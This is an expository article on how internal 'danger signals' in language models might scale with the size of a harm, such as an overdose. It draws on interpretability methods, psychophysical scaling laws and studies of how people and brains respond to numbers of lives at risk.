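# How danger signals inside language models scale with the size of a harm

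## What a danger signal is and what curves it could follow

A danger signal is a number that researchers compute from a language model's internal state to measure how strongly a text resembles writing about danger or fear. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes such a signal in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers changed only the dose in a message from a user who reports having taken Tylenol, a painkiller that damages the liver in overdose, and the signal rose as the dose climbed to life-threatening levels.

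That result shows the direction in which the signal changes, but not the shape of its curve. If a signal climbs steeply over the first few tablets and then levels off, it can put every dose in the right order and still barely separate a dangerous dose from a lethal one. A monitoring system built on such a signal would treat those two doses alike. Accounts of the Tylenol experiment suggest different curves. Anthropic describes a fear pattern that activates more strongly as the dose grows, which fits a smooth climb. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a summary from a neuroscience group at Stanford, places the rise where the dose crosses into unsafe levels, which fits a threshold.

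### How a text becomes a number

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these numbers, partly using information from earlier tokens, so the list for "bank" differs between a text about rivers and a text about loans. These lists are the model's activations. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, has 24 layers and 896 numbers per token at each layer.

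A list of 896 numbers can be treated as a point in a space of 896 dimensions, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Danger signals rest on the assumption that some properties of a text correspond to directions in this space. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use the example of furriness. If an activation extends far along the furriness direction, the model is representing the text at that layer as strongly involving fur.

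Subtraction is a simple way to find a direction. A researcher collects texts about danger and texts for comparison, runs both sets through the model, averages the activations of each set and takes the difference:

danger direction = average activation (danger texts) − average activation (comparison texts)

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, using 1,000 machine-written stories for each side of each pair. Matched stories share their premise, characters and genre, so most of the content unrelated to the concept cancels out.

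Measuring a curve takes a more precise direction than sorting stories into two groups does. Directions built from only eight stories per side sorted unseen stories well. For the median concept, a story from one side outscored a story from the other 81 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the model. But two directions built from separate sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means identical. With the full set of stories, the similarity between directions from two halves rose above 0.99. Two poorly matched directions could therefore sort most stories the same way and still produce different curves against dose.

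The choice of comparison text can also affect the curve's shape. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes subtracting the opposite of a property from subtracting its absence, so danger minus calm is a different direction from danger minus neutral text. In the Tylenol case, Anthropic found that the "calm" pattern falls while the "afraid" pattern rises. A signal built on fear minus calm would combine both changes, and its curve might not match the shape of either.

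The token at which the researcher takes the reading also matters. *HARC* (2026), a paper on safety training, applies the same subtraction to harmful and harmless instructions and gets a direction for harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and a direction for refusal at a token after it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between a harm direction and the refusal direction downstream of it, so the two can be almost perpendicular. The Tylenol readings come from just before the reply, where information about an upcoming refusal may also be present, so a rise there could partly reflect a growing tendency to decline the request.

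Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about a direction is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location within it, the definition of the property and the dataset. They cite a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Simple readouts of the board reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when researchers labelled the discs black or white, and 99 per cent when they labelled them "mine" or "yours". "Danger" can be defined in at least as many ways, since it could mean danger to the user, danger to other people or a character's fear.

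### Projection, cosine similarity and probes

Once researchers have a direction, they need a rule for reading an activation against it. Write *h* for the activation, *d* for the direction and |*h*| for the length of *h*. The dot product *h·d* multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. Then:

projection = *h·d* / |*d*|

cosine similarity = *h·d* / (|*h*| |*d*|)

If an activation is (3, 4) and a direction is (1, 0), the projection is 3 and the cosine similarity is 0.6. Doubling the activation to (6, 8) doubles the projection to 6 and leaves the cosine similarity at 0.6. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) explains that the projection depends on the activation's length, which the cosine similarity divides out.

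Activation length varies widely between models. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) reports average lengths of 39.6 for a Llama model, 783.2 for a Qwen model and 22.7 for a Mistral model. A projection of 10 would be about a quarter of the average activation length in the Llama model but just over one per cent in the Qwen model, so raw projections from different models are not directly comparable.

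Cosine similarity avoids this problem, but it cannot exceed 1, so it flattens as the projection grows. Suppose that rising danger pushes the activation along *d* while the component at right angles to *d* keeps a fixed length of 10. As the projection doubles from 2 to 4, 8 and 16, the cosine for the same activations rises from 0.20 to 0.37, 0.62 and 0.85. The distortion stays under 5 per cent below a cosine of about 0.3, but it grows quickly after that.

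It is less clear whether the cosine discards anything important. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested seven models on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers given activations rescaled to equal length did almost as well as those given the originals, while classifiers given only the length did little better than chance. This suggests that the angle carries the concept. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, however, Llorente-Saguer (2026) treats distance along a direction as the concept's intensity and uses angles because they remove intensity. The two positions are compatible, since Aparin and Gaintseva tested which class a text belongs to, whereas a dose curve measures degree. An experiment on doses would therefore benefit from reporting both the angle and the distance along the direction.

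A third option is a probe, which uses weights *w* and a constant *b*, fitted so that the score *w·h* + *b* is high for dangerous texts and low for others. Fitting sometimes works where subtracting averages does not. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes groups of activations that overlap heavily along the line between their averages, though a fitted linear classifier separates them fairly well. Many probes convert the score into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which turns scores of 2, 4 and 8 into 0.88, 0.98 and 0.9997. Probabilities that level off are therefore weak evidence of saturation unless the raw scores level off too.

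All these readings assume that further along the direction means more danger. Chris Olah included a version of this assumption, which he called "intensity as scaling", in his definition of a linear representation in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). It holds that stretching the representation of a feature should give the same feature at a higher intensity. He added that he was not confident the definition would last. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points to exceptions in features that store a value, such as the cosine of an angle, as a position along a direction. Stretching one of those gives a different value rather than a stronger version of the same one.

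For properties that come in degrees, such as weight or loudness, Beckmann and Queloz expect the size of an activation to follow the degree. For other properties, they interpret the size as the strength of the evidence that the property is present, or as its prominence in the text. A danger signal could be of either kind, so its rise between 4,000 and 8,000 mg in the Tylenol case might track how severe the overdose is or how plainly the message describes an overdose. If it tracks the strength of the evidence, the signal would saturate once the message clearly described an overdose, even if the model represented severity well somewhere else.

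The usual checks on a direction do not show which curve it follows. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), for instance, projects unseen vignettes onto its threat directions and compares those that contain a threat with those that don't and with unrelated texts. This is a sensible test of whether the directions represent threat, but it does not test how the projection changes as the threat grows.

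A danger signal also does not imply that the model feels anything. The direction comes from averages of the model's activations over texts, and a high reading means that the current activations resemble those averages. Anthropic says its results do not show whether language models have feelings or subjective experiences.

### The candidate curves

Let *x* be the dose and *s* the signal. In each formula below, *a* is a baseline and *b* sets the overall size of the response.

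| Curve | Formula | What repeated doubling of the dose does |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | s = a + bx | Each rise is twice the one before |
| Logarithmic | s = a + b ln x | Each rise is the same |
| Power law | s = a + bxᵖ | Each rise is 2ᵖ times the one before |
| Saturating (Hill) | s = a + bxⁿ / (xⁿ + Kⁿ) | The rises grow, then shrink towards nothing |
| Step | s = a below T, and a + b from T upwards | One jump, at the doubling that crosses T |

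The power law is linear when its exponent *p* is 1, and its shape approaches the logarithm as *p* falls towards 0. Researchers often call *p* the Stevens exponent, after the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens, who applied power laws to human sensation in the 1950s.

The Hill curve comes from biochemistry, and pharmacologists use it to describe how the response to a drug grows with the dose. *K* is the dose that produces half of the maximum response, and *n* sets the steepness of the curve. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the maximum takes an 81-fold increase in dose when *n* is 1 but only a threefold increase when *n* is 4. As *n* increases further, the curve approaches a step at *K*.

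The next table applies four of these curves to six doses, each double the last. The linear, logarithmic and square-root columns are scaled to run from 0 at the lowest dose to 1 at the highest. The Hill column is unscaled and uses a half-point of 10,000 mg and an exponent of 4, which are illustrative rather than clinical values.

| Dose (mg) | Linear | Logarithmic | Square root (p = 0.5) | Hill (illustrative) |
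|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.09 | about 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.002 |
| 4,000 | 0.23 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 8,000 | 0.48 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 16,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |

All four curves rank the doses in the same order, so a rank correlation between dose and signal, a common summary of such data, would equal 1 in every column. The curves differ in the spacing between signal values. By 4,000 mg the logarithmic signal has covered 60 per cent of its range, while the Hill signal has barely risen.

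Some pairs of doses also distinguish the curves much better than others, and widening the range of doses helps far more than adding doses within a narrow range. Between 4,000 and 8,000 mg the four signals rise by similar amounts, from 0.20 for the logarithm to about 0.27 for the Hill curve, so an experiment with only those two doses would hardly distinguish the curves. Adding a 6,000 mg dose would not help much. If each curve were rescaled to run from 0 at 4,000 mg to 1 at 8,000 mg, the value at 6,000 mg would be 0.50 for the linear curve, 0.54 for the square root and 0.58 for the logarithm.

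Of the candidate curves, only the step fails to rank the doses. With a threshold at 10,000 mg, it gives the same reading for the first five doses and a higher one for the sixth. A Hill curve that saturates early is harder to detect because it still ranks the doses perfectly. With the half-point lowered to 1,000 mg and the exponent still at 4, it gives 0.9998 at 8,000 mg and 0.99998 at 16,000 mg, a difference of about 0.0002.

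A gap in the signal between two doses is useful only if it is large compared with how much the signal moves for other reasons, such as a change of wording. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of that scatter gives the discriminability index, d′. Suppose the scatter from rewording follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The logarithmic signal then separates every neighbouring pair of doses with a d′ of 2, and a single cut-off would sort about 84 per cent of messages correctly. The linear signal has a d′ of about 5 between 8,000 and 16,000 mg but only 0.3 between 500 and 1,000 mg, where a cut-off would be right about 56 per cent of the time. With the early-saturating Hill curve, a cut-off between 8,000 and 16,000 mg would be right only about half the time.

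### Ordering and measuring

In 1946 Stevens classified measurement scales by which comparisons between their numbers are meaningful. On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful. On an interval scale, the sizes of differences are meaningful too, and on a ratio scale, so are statements such as "twice as much". A danger signal looks like a ratio scale because a projection is an ordinary number that anyone can subtract or divide, but the claim that the resulting differences and ratios describe danger needs evidence.

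Showing that a danger signal puts doses in the right order requires the least evidence. The signal must rise whenever the dose does, across many wordings, and stay the same when a harmless number grows instead. But evidence about order can't identify the curve, because any increasing transformation preserves order. For example, squaring a set of positive readings or taking their logarithms changes the shape of the curve but leaves every rank the same.

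An example of an interval claim is that going from 4,000 to 8,000 mg adds as much danger as going from 8,000 to 16,000 mg. Projection and cosine similarity can give different results on whether two such gaps are equal, as the calculation with a fixed length of 10 showed, and a logistic probe may differ from both. One remedy is to look for something outside the signal, such as the model's ratings or choices, that changes by equal amounts when the signal does. Another is conjoint measurement, a theory that Gérard Debreu, and separately Duncan Luce and John Tukey, developed in the 1960s. The experimenter varies two factors, such as the dose and the body weight of the person who took it. If the ranking of all the combinations meets certain consistency conditions, it determines an interval scale for what each factor contributes.

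Ratios also need a zero that means "no danger", but the zero of a danger signal is usually a by-product of how the signal is measured. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026), for example, measures a different property along a direction, with zero set at the average projection of a set of reference prompts and one unit equal to one standard deviation of those projections. A different reference set would give a different zero. If readings of 1 and 2 became 3 and 4, their difference would still be 1, but their ratio would fall from 2 to 1.33. So on such a scale, the statement that 8,000 mg registers as twice as dangerous as 4,000 mg has no fixed meaning.

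The missing zero can also distort a fitted curve. For example, if a signal is exactly linear, with a baseline of 10 and one more unit for every 1,000 mg, it will be 11 at 1,000 mg and 26 at 16,000 mg. A researcher who leaves out the baseline and fits a power law to those two points will get an exponent of about 0.31 and wrongly report that the signal is strongly compressed.

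## How people and brains scale numbers and harm

Since the nineteenth century, psychologists have studied how a person's inner response grows with the size of a stimulus. This field, psychophysics, produced the logarithmic and power curves that are now candidates for describing how a danger signal scales with harm. In experiments with lights, sounds and electric shocks, the response grew proportionally more slowly than the stimulus in some cases and faster in others. In later experiments on deaths and moral wrongs, the curve often depended on how the experimenter asked the question.

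### Weber's law and Fechner's logarithm

In the 1830s the German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber found that the smallest change people could notice in a weight or other stimulus was roughly a fixed fraction of its starting intensity. This is Weber's law, ΔS = kS, where S is the intensity, ΔS the just-noticeable difference and k the Weber fraction. Lubashevsky (2018), in *Psychophysical laws as reflection of mental space properties*, gives typical fractions of 0.04 for the length of a line, 0.08 for brightness and 0.1 for loudness. A person who can just tell a 100 mm line from a 104 mm line could therefore just tell a 1,000 mm line from one of about 1,040 mm.

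The law is only approximate. At very low intensities, noise in the senses makes changes harder to notice than the formula predicts, so researchers often add a constant to it. *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes*, a meta-analysis, found that animals roughly follow the law on average but vary widely. In a few of the experiments, larger magnitudes were easier to tell apart than smaller ones.

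Gustav Fechner turned Weber's law into a scale of sensation in 1860. He assumed that every just-noticeable difference adds the same amount of sensation at every intensity. With a Weber fraction of 0.1, each step multiplies the intensity by 1.1, so going from 1 to 10 takes about 24 steps, as does going from 10 to 100. Equal ratios of intensity therefore add equal amounts of sensation. For very small steps, the assumption becomes dM = c dS/S, where M is the sensation and S is the intensity. Integrating both sides gives M = c ln S + constant.

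Weber's data cannot test the assumption of equal steps, because they record only which pairs people confuse. People could confuse two loud sounds as often as two quiet ones even if the loud pair differed more in felt loudness. *A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception* describes one problem for Fechner. When researchers added up the just-noticeable differences for two kinds of sound, the totals did not predict how loud each one seemed.

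### Stevens and magnitude estimation

Stevens asked people to judge the size of a sensation directly. In a typical version of his method, magnitude estimation, the experimenter shows a light, tells the participant to call its brightness 10, and asks them to rate other lights in proportion. A light that looks twice as bright should get 20. The experimenter then plots the logarithm of the estimates against the logarithm of the intensities. A straight line indicates a power law, and its slope is the exponent.

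The exponents vary widely. *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli* (Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli, 2024) cites 0.33 for the brightness of a small target and 3.5 for electric shock to the fingertips. Lubashevsky gives 0.5 for brightness, because the exponent changes with the viewing conditions. The values below for loudness and line length also come from Lubashevsky.

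| Quantity | Stevens exponent | What doubling the intensity does to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small target | 0.33 | Multiplies it by 1.26 |
| Loudness | 0.67 | Multiplies it by 1.59 |
| Length of a line | 1.0 | Doubles it |
| Electric shock | 3.5 | Multiplies it by 11.3 |

Shock is the only painful stimulus in the table and the only one whose felt intensity expands, so compression is not a general rule for harmful stimuli. The exponent may depend on how wide a physical range people have to cover. Lubashevsky describes a proposal by the psychologist Robert Teghtsoonian that all senses share roughly the same span of felt magnitudes, about 1.5 powers of ten, and that the exponent adjusts to fit each physical range into it. An exponent of 0.33 would then correspond to a physical range of about 35,000 to 1, and an exponent of 3.5 to a range of less than 3 to 1. If harm worked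 the same way, death tolls running from one to millions would have to be compressed, while drug doses between harmless and lethal might not. This is an extrapolation from the senses, and the pattern is loose even there. Using a wider collection of data, Donald Laming found that another of Teghtsoonian's supposed constants varies substantially.

Magnitude estimates are also biased. People overestimate weak stimuli and underestimate strong ones, which flattens the curve and lowers the exponent, and their estimates shift with the stimuli they have just judged. *On the difficulty to think in ratios* argues that the procedure itself is biased.

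### Do the two laws really differ?

Stevens presented his power law as a refutation of Fechner's logarithmic law. When the exponent is small, the two laws are hard to tell apart over a narrow range, but they cannot both describe the same average response over a wide range. A power law with an exponent of 3.5 does not resemble a logarithm over any useful range.

Donald MacKay suggested how both could be right. If the nervous system codes both the intensity S and the felt magnitude M logarithmically, and a person compares them by matching the two firing rates linearly, then a ln M = b ln S + c, which rearranges to M = kS^(b/a). The estimates follow a power law even though both codes are logarithmic, and the exponent reflects the relation between the codes.

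Zhou and colleagues reconcile the laws differently, by separating the average response from its noise. They assume that ratings reflect the average internal response μ(s) to a stimulus s, while the ability to tell neighbouring stimuli apart depends on how steeply that average rises compared with the noise σ(s):

sensitivity = |μ′(s)| / σ(s)

Weber's law requires sensitivity, the slope of the response divided by its noise, to fall in proportion to 1/s. A logarithmic response with constant noise satisfies the law because the slope of a logarithm is 1/s. A linear response also satisfies it if the noise grows in proportion to s. More generally, a power-law response sᵖ satisfies it if the noise is a fixed fraction f of the average response. The slope is then p·sᵖ⁻¹ and the noise is f·sᵖ, so the sensitivity is p/(f·s), which follows Weber's law for any exponent, including 3.5. Zhou and colleagues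 used a more general version of this model to accurately predict people's intensity ratings for five sensory attributes from how well they could tell stimuli apart.

The two laws predict different average responses, but discrimination experiments alone can't show which prediction is right. The same applies to a danger signal. The earlier d′ calculations for Tylenol doses assumed a scatter of 0.1 at every dose. If rewording a message moves the signal more at high doses than at low ones, a linear signal could separate high doses no better than a logarithmic one. A researcher would have to measure the scatter at each dose to find out.

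### Neurons tuned to number

Weber's law also describes rough judgements of how many things are present. Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller looked for its source in monkeys. They showed a monkey one to five dots and then, after a short delay, a second display, and the monkey had to indicate whether the number was the same. In 2002 they reported that many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, each fired most for a particular number. A neuron that fired most for four dots fired somewhat less for three or five, and even less for one or two.

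These tuning curves grew wider as the preferred number rose, so four and five produced more similar activity than one and two did. In a 2003 follow-up, Nieder and Miller replotted the curves on different axes. The curves were lopsided on a linear axis, with a longer tail towards large numbers, but became nearly symmetrical and about equally wide on a logarithmic axis or one compressed by a small exponent. A compressed scale with constant noise therefore describes the recordings simply.

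In such a code, the set of active neurons represents the size of a number, and no single neuron fires more and more as the number grows. A danger signal, by contrast, is a single reading that should rise with the harm.

Stanislas Dehaene proposed that people place numbers on a mental number line. People take longer to pick the larger of 8 and 9 than the larger of 2 and 9, as if 8 and 9 lay closer together on the line. Dehaene and colleagues also found that people respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large ones with the right. In 2008 they asked the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with few number words, to place quantities from one to ten along a line. The Mundurucu gave small quantities more space, following a roughly logarithmic scale, while American adults spaced written numerals evenly. Schooling and notation can apparently change how people space numbers.

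Randy Gallistel and Rochel Gelman have defended a rival account, in which the mental number line is linear and the noise grows with the number. Zhou and colleagues argue that both accounts predict the same errors when people compare two quantities.

Moral comparisons show a distance effect similar to the one for numbers. In *Moral severity is represented as a domain general magnitude*, one group of participants established the relative severity of 20 violations, and a second group decided which violation was worse in every possible pair. The second group's response times depended on how far apart the two violations were in severity. This suggests that people place wrongs on a scale of severity, though response times alone can't show whether that scale is compressed.

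### Why common sizes get most of the scale

Efficient coding theory offers a reason for compression, which is that a nervous system with limited capacity should devote most of it to the values it meets most often. Suppose a response runs from 0 to 1 with the same noise at every level, so that only a limited number of levels can be distinguished. The system carries the most information when it uses all of these levels equally often. The response to a number x must then equal the share of encounters in which the number is x or smaller, so the slope of the response curve at x equals the frequency of x.

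If numbers from 1 to 1,000 occur with a frequency proportional to 1/x, adding up the frequencies up to x gives a response of ln x / ln 1,000. This is a logarithmic code, and numbers up to about 32 take up half of its range. If all the numbers are equally common, the code is linear and numbers up to about 500 take up half of the range. If the frequency falls as 1/x², numbers up to about 2 take up half of the range, and the curve levels off much sooner than a logarithm would.

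The logarithm therefore depends on both a particular distribution of numbers and what the code optimises. A system that minimises its average squared error, instead of maximising information, should make the slope of its code proportional to the cube root of each number's frequency. With the same 1/x distribution, this produces a power law with an exponent of 2/3.

In 2009, Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara applied a closely related idea to deaths. As *Searching Choices* explains, they proposed that a person judges a death toll by comparing it with other tolls drawn from memory. The person's shock is the proportion of those tolls that the new one equals or exceeds. For someone who remembers eight events that killed 2, 3, 4, 6, 12, 15, 300 and 5,000 people, a toll of 10 exceeds half of them and a toll of 20 exceeds three quarters. Tolls of 1,000 and 1,010 both exceed seven of the eight,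 so the extra ten deaths add no shock. Most deadly events kill few people, so most remembered tolls are small, and people become most sensitive to differences between small tolls.

The account predicts that people who often hear of mass deaths will distinguish better between large tolls. In a test Olivola describes in the British Academy Review (2010), respondents in Japan and the United States, where large disasters are relatively rare, lost more sensitivity as tolls rose than respondents in India and Indonesia. The four countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. But if the account is right, people's sensitivity to rising tolls isn't fixed and would change with the news they follow.

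### Psychophysical numbing

Experiments on how people value lives mostly find compression, though its strength depends heavily on the wording. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) cites an experiment in which judgements of the death tolls of wars followed a power law with an exponent of 0.32. With that exponent, a death toll nine times as large seems about twice as large. (The paper gives "about three times", which would need an exponent of 0.5.) When the experimenters expressed the same totals as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, which is almost exactly linear.

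Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues called this loss of sensitivity psychophysical numbing and looked for it in decisions about aid. In one of their studies, 54 students compared government programmes in pairs. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with the same transport or employment project, never with each other, and favoured the small-camp programme more. On a scale from −6 to 6, the average preference for the aid programme was 0.45 when the camp was small and −0.20 when it was large.

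In another of their studies, 162 students considered whether to send a plane carrying water-purification equipment to a camp, where it would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They rated the benefit of sending it at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and they decided to send it 93 per cent of the time for small camps and 59 per cent for large ones. These figures exclude students who believed the plane would save substantially more lives in the small camps.

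A further 165 students set the minimum number of lives that a medical treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. About 65 per cent set a higher minimum when the disease killed more people. Their median was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. Another 28 per cent gave the same figure for every disease, with a median of 100 lives. When the students later saw side by side how many lives each treatment saved, only about 16 per cent ranked the treatments by the proportion of patients saved.

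A compressed curve would explain these choices. With an exponent of 0.32, saving 4,500 of 11,000 people reduces the felt loss about ten times as much as saving 4,500 of 250,000. But a preference for saving a larger share of people would explain the choices equally well, since 4,500 is 41 per cent of the small camp and under 2 per cent of the large one. The aid experiments are therefore weaker evidence about the scaling curve for deaths than the estimates for wars.

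The two refugee studies have also replicated unevenly. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated them in *Numbing or sensitization*, with 4,799 participants in five rounds. The study with the water plane replicated twice. Its partial eta squared, a measure of the share of variation that an effect explains, was 0.62 and 0.24 in the replications, against 0.55 in the original. The study with paired programmes failed to replicate three times, and each time participants showed the opposite effect, preferring to save the smaller proportion. Ziano and colleagues list the comparison procedure among the possible causes.

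### Can concern fall as deaths rise?

Slovic (2023) argues in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, an essay that first appeared in 2007, that compression cannot explain indifference to genocide, because a compressed curve still rises and a strong response to the first deaths would persist as the toll grew. He proposes that compassion can collapse, so that large numbers produce less concern than small ones. In *Valuing life* (2024) he puts the claim as "the more who die, the less we care".

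His experimental evidence comes mainly from very small groups. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked some people in Israel to contribute to a treatment costing 1.5 million shekels for one sick child, and asked others to contribute to treatment with the same total cost for a group of eight. The single child received much more. Yet when other participants had to choose between one child and the remaining seven, 69 per cent chose the seven. People evidently could take the number into account, but did so mainly when they could compare the options directly. The drop in donations from one child to eight is also weak evidence of how people respond to the difference between 1,000 deaths and 100,000.

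The advantage of a single identified victim is weaker than the best-known experiments suggest. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of only 0.05. In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman used hypothetical donations to repeat an experiment that Slovic relies on, in which people had given more to Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, than to millions of hungry people described in statistics. They found no support for the effect.

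Outside the laboratory, people's responses often grow with the number of deaths. *The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid* found that donations after natural disasters depend on the number of people killed, but not on the number of survivors who need help. *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic* fitted power laws relating each country's daily deaths to the death-related language of its Twitter users. The statistically significant exponents ranged from 0.085 to 0.36, so the use of this language rose with deaths, but much more slowly than deaths did. *Uneven patterns of cross-border media coverage following natural disasters* found that foreign news coverage clearly increases only for disasters with at least 100 deaths, which looks more like a threshold than a logarithm.

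### Lives and money in a brain scanner

Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, tested the competing curves with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In the scanner, 25 UK residents read 200 short headlines about real threats to life, half of them in the UK and half in 56 other countries. Each headline gave a number of people, a country and a cause. After two seconds, the word "alive" or "dead" appeared beneath it.

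In another 100 trials, credits were at risk. These were the participant's entries in a lottery for two £50 prizes. The numbers of lives and credits fell into the same five bands: 1, 2–10, 11–50, 51–500 and more than 500. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler looked for brain regions where activity rose or fell with the logarithm of the number at risk.

As the number of credits increased, activity rose in visual areas and part of the prefrontal cortex, and no region showed a decrease. As the number of lives at home increased, activity fell in many regions, including an area near the right temple that other researchers have linked to thinking about other people. It did not rise anywhere. The responses to the number of lives at home and the number of credits differed significantly in eleven clusters.

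For lives abroad, activity rose with the number in part of the visual cortex, but many other regions responded weakly to one life, more strongly to intermediate numbers and weakly again to more than 500. In the university's press release, *University of Sussex neuroscientists reveal limits of human compassion for global crises*, Harris (2026) writes that activity broadly decreases wherever the lives are, but also describes this rise and fall for lives abroad as an inverted U.

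These results are the most direct evidence for a falling response, but they do not show that concern itself falls. Participants stood to lose their own credits, while the lives at stake were those of strangers, so the two kinds of trial differed in who would bear the loss as well as in what could be lost. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler also tested for the inverted U only after seeing signs of it in the same data. A fit to the logarithm can detect a rise or fall but cannot distinguish a logarithm from a power law.

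Other measurements from the same people rose with the number. In three brain regions chosen in advance for their link to other people's pain, the difference between the responses to "dead" and "alive" grew with the number of victims. After the scan, participants rated headlines about more people as more negative. They also divided imaginary budgets of up to £100,000 per project to save people from floods. On average they gave £13,175 to save one person in the United Kingdom, about £14,900 to save five, £23,000 to save 32 and £76,000 to save 10,812. Spending rose less than sixfold while the number of lives rose more than ten-thousandfold. The £100,000 limit may have held down the largest amounts, but few participants reached it for the small groups, where spending already rose much more slowly than the number of lives. Within this one group of 25 people, responses rose or fell with the number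 of lives at risk, depending on what the researchers measured.

### Rating how wrong a harm is

Moral judgements also respond to the size of a harm. Rottman and Young (2019) asked 426 adults to judge pairs of acts that differed only in dose, such as "occasionally" against "regularly" or a millimetre against a centimetre. Dose clearly affected how wrong harmful acts seemed, but it mattered much less for acts that people consider impure. *Is an eye truly for an eye* (Tan, Anderson and Basu) found in four experiments with 1,617 people that the size of an act affects judgements of moral responsibility more for good acts than for bad ones. However, comparisons between two doses cannot show the shape of the curve that relates dose to judgement.

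Ratings on a labelled scale, such as 1 for "not at all wrong" to 7 for "extremely wrong", pose a further problem because people adjust the scale to the case in front of them. Someone can call a dog big because it is big for a pet, though it is small for a mammal. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026) showed in nine experiments that participants using labelled scales could appear to judge a humiliating prank as immoral as a war crime involving murder, or more immoral. One person may rate the prank against other pranks while another rates the murder against other war crimes, so the researcher compares numbers from different scales.

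The absurd rankings disappeared when the experimenters used magnitude estimation with an explicit moral benchmark. For example, they might tell participants that stealing a wallet counts as 10, then ask how many times worse, or less bad, another act is. The benchmark gives everyone the same reference point, and the open-ended numbers let participants rate an act as a thousand times worse, which they can't do on a seven-point scale.

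The choice of scale can also reverse a finding. The same paper revisited a recent study of moral luck, the question of whether people blame someone more when an identical act turns out badly. When magnitude estimation replaced the labelled scale, the results supported essentially the opposite conclusion. Researchers who ask a language model to rate harms from 1 to 10, one prompt at a time, risk the same error.

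## How language models encode the size of numbers

A danger signal can scale with a dose only if the model represents the dose's size. Researchers have described this representation as numbers spaced logarithmically, as values that a linear probe can recover, as a separate circle for each digit, and as a blend of size and spelling. Most of these descriptions are compatible because each describes a different part of the same activations. The overall spacing looks logarithmic over a wide range of numbers, at least in the small models that researchers have tested most closely. It is much less clear that models rely on this spacing when they judge a quantity.

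### From numeral to quantity

A model receives a numeral as one or more tokens, depending on the model. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) compares two models. Llama 3 8B has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so "500" is one token and "8000" takes at least two. Mistral 7B uses one token per digit. In both models the tokens are arbitrary labels, and the model has to learn from text that 8000 is more than 500.

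Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave Llama 2 and Mistral models addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits and fitted a linear probe at each layer to estimate the numbers' values. As a model reads "12345678" digit by digit, a probe can recover 12 at the second digit and 123 at the third. In the first layer of the smaller Llama model, the probe's estimates depended mainly on how many digits the number had. By layer 10, they were close to the true values.

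Probes can also recover numbers from a model's internal representations of ordinary sentences. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on texts including medical and culinary ones. In most cases the best probes identified more than 90 per cent of numbers they had not seen in training, with the weakest results in the first and last layers. In one small model, probes trained on arithmetic prompts transferred poorly to natural text. A researcher studying how a model represents a dose should therefore train the probe on natural text rather than arithmetic.

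### Logarithmic spacing and linear probes

"Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly", by Zhu, Dai and Sui, used linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number, so each doubling of a number adds one unit to the probe's output. The spacing is therefore logarithmic, although the title seems to imply that 2,000 lies twice as far along some direction as 1,000. The probes recovered the numbers only approximately. At every layer, fewer than half of the estimates fell within 1 per cent of the true number, and nonlinear probes did no better.

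In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) tested the spacing more directly, using groups of numbers near successive powers of ten. They used two methods to reduce each activation to a position on a line. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, without using the numbers' values. Partial least squares (PLS) uses those values to look for a direction along which the activations change with them.

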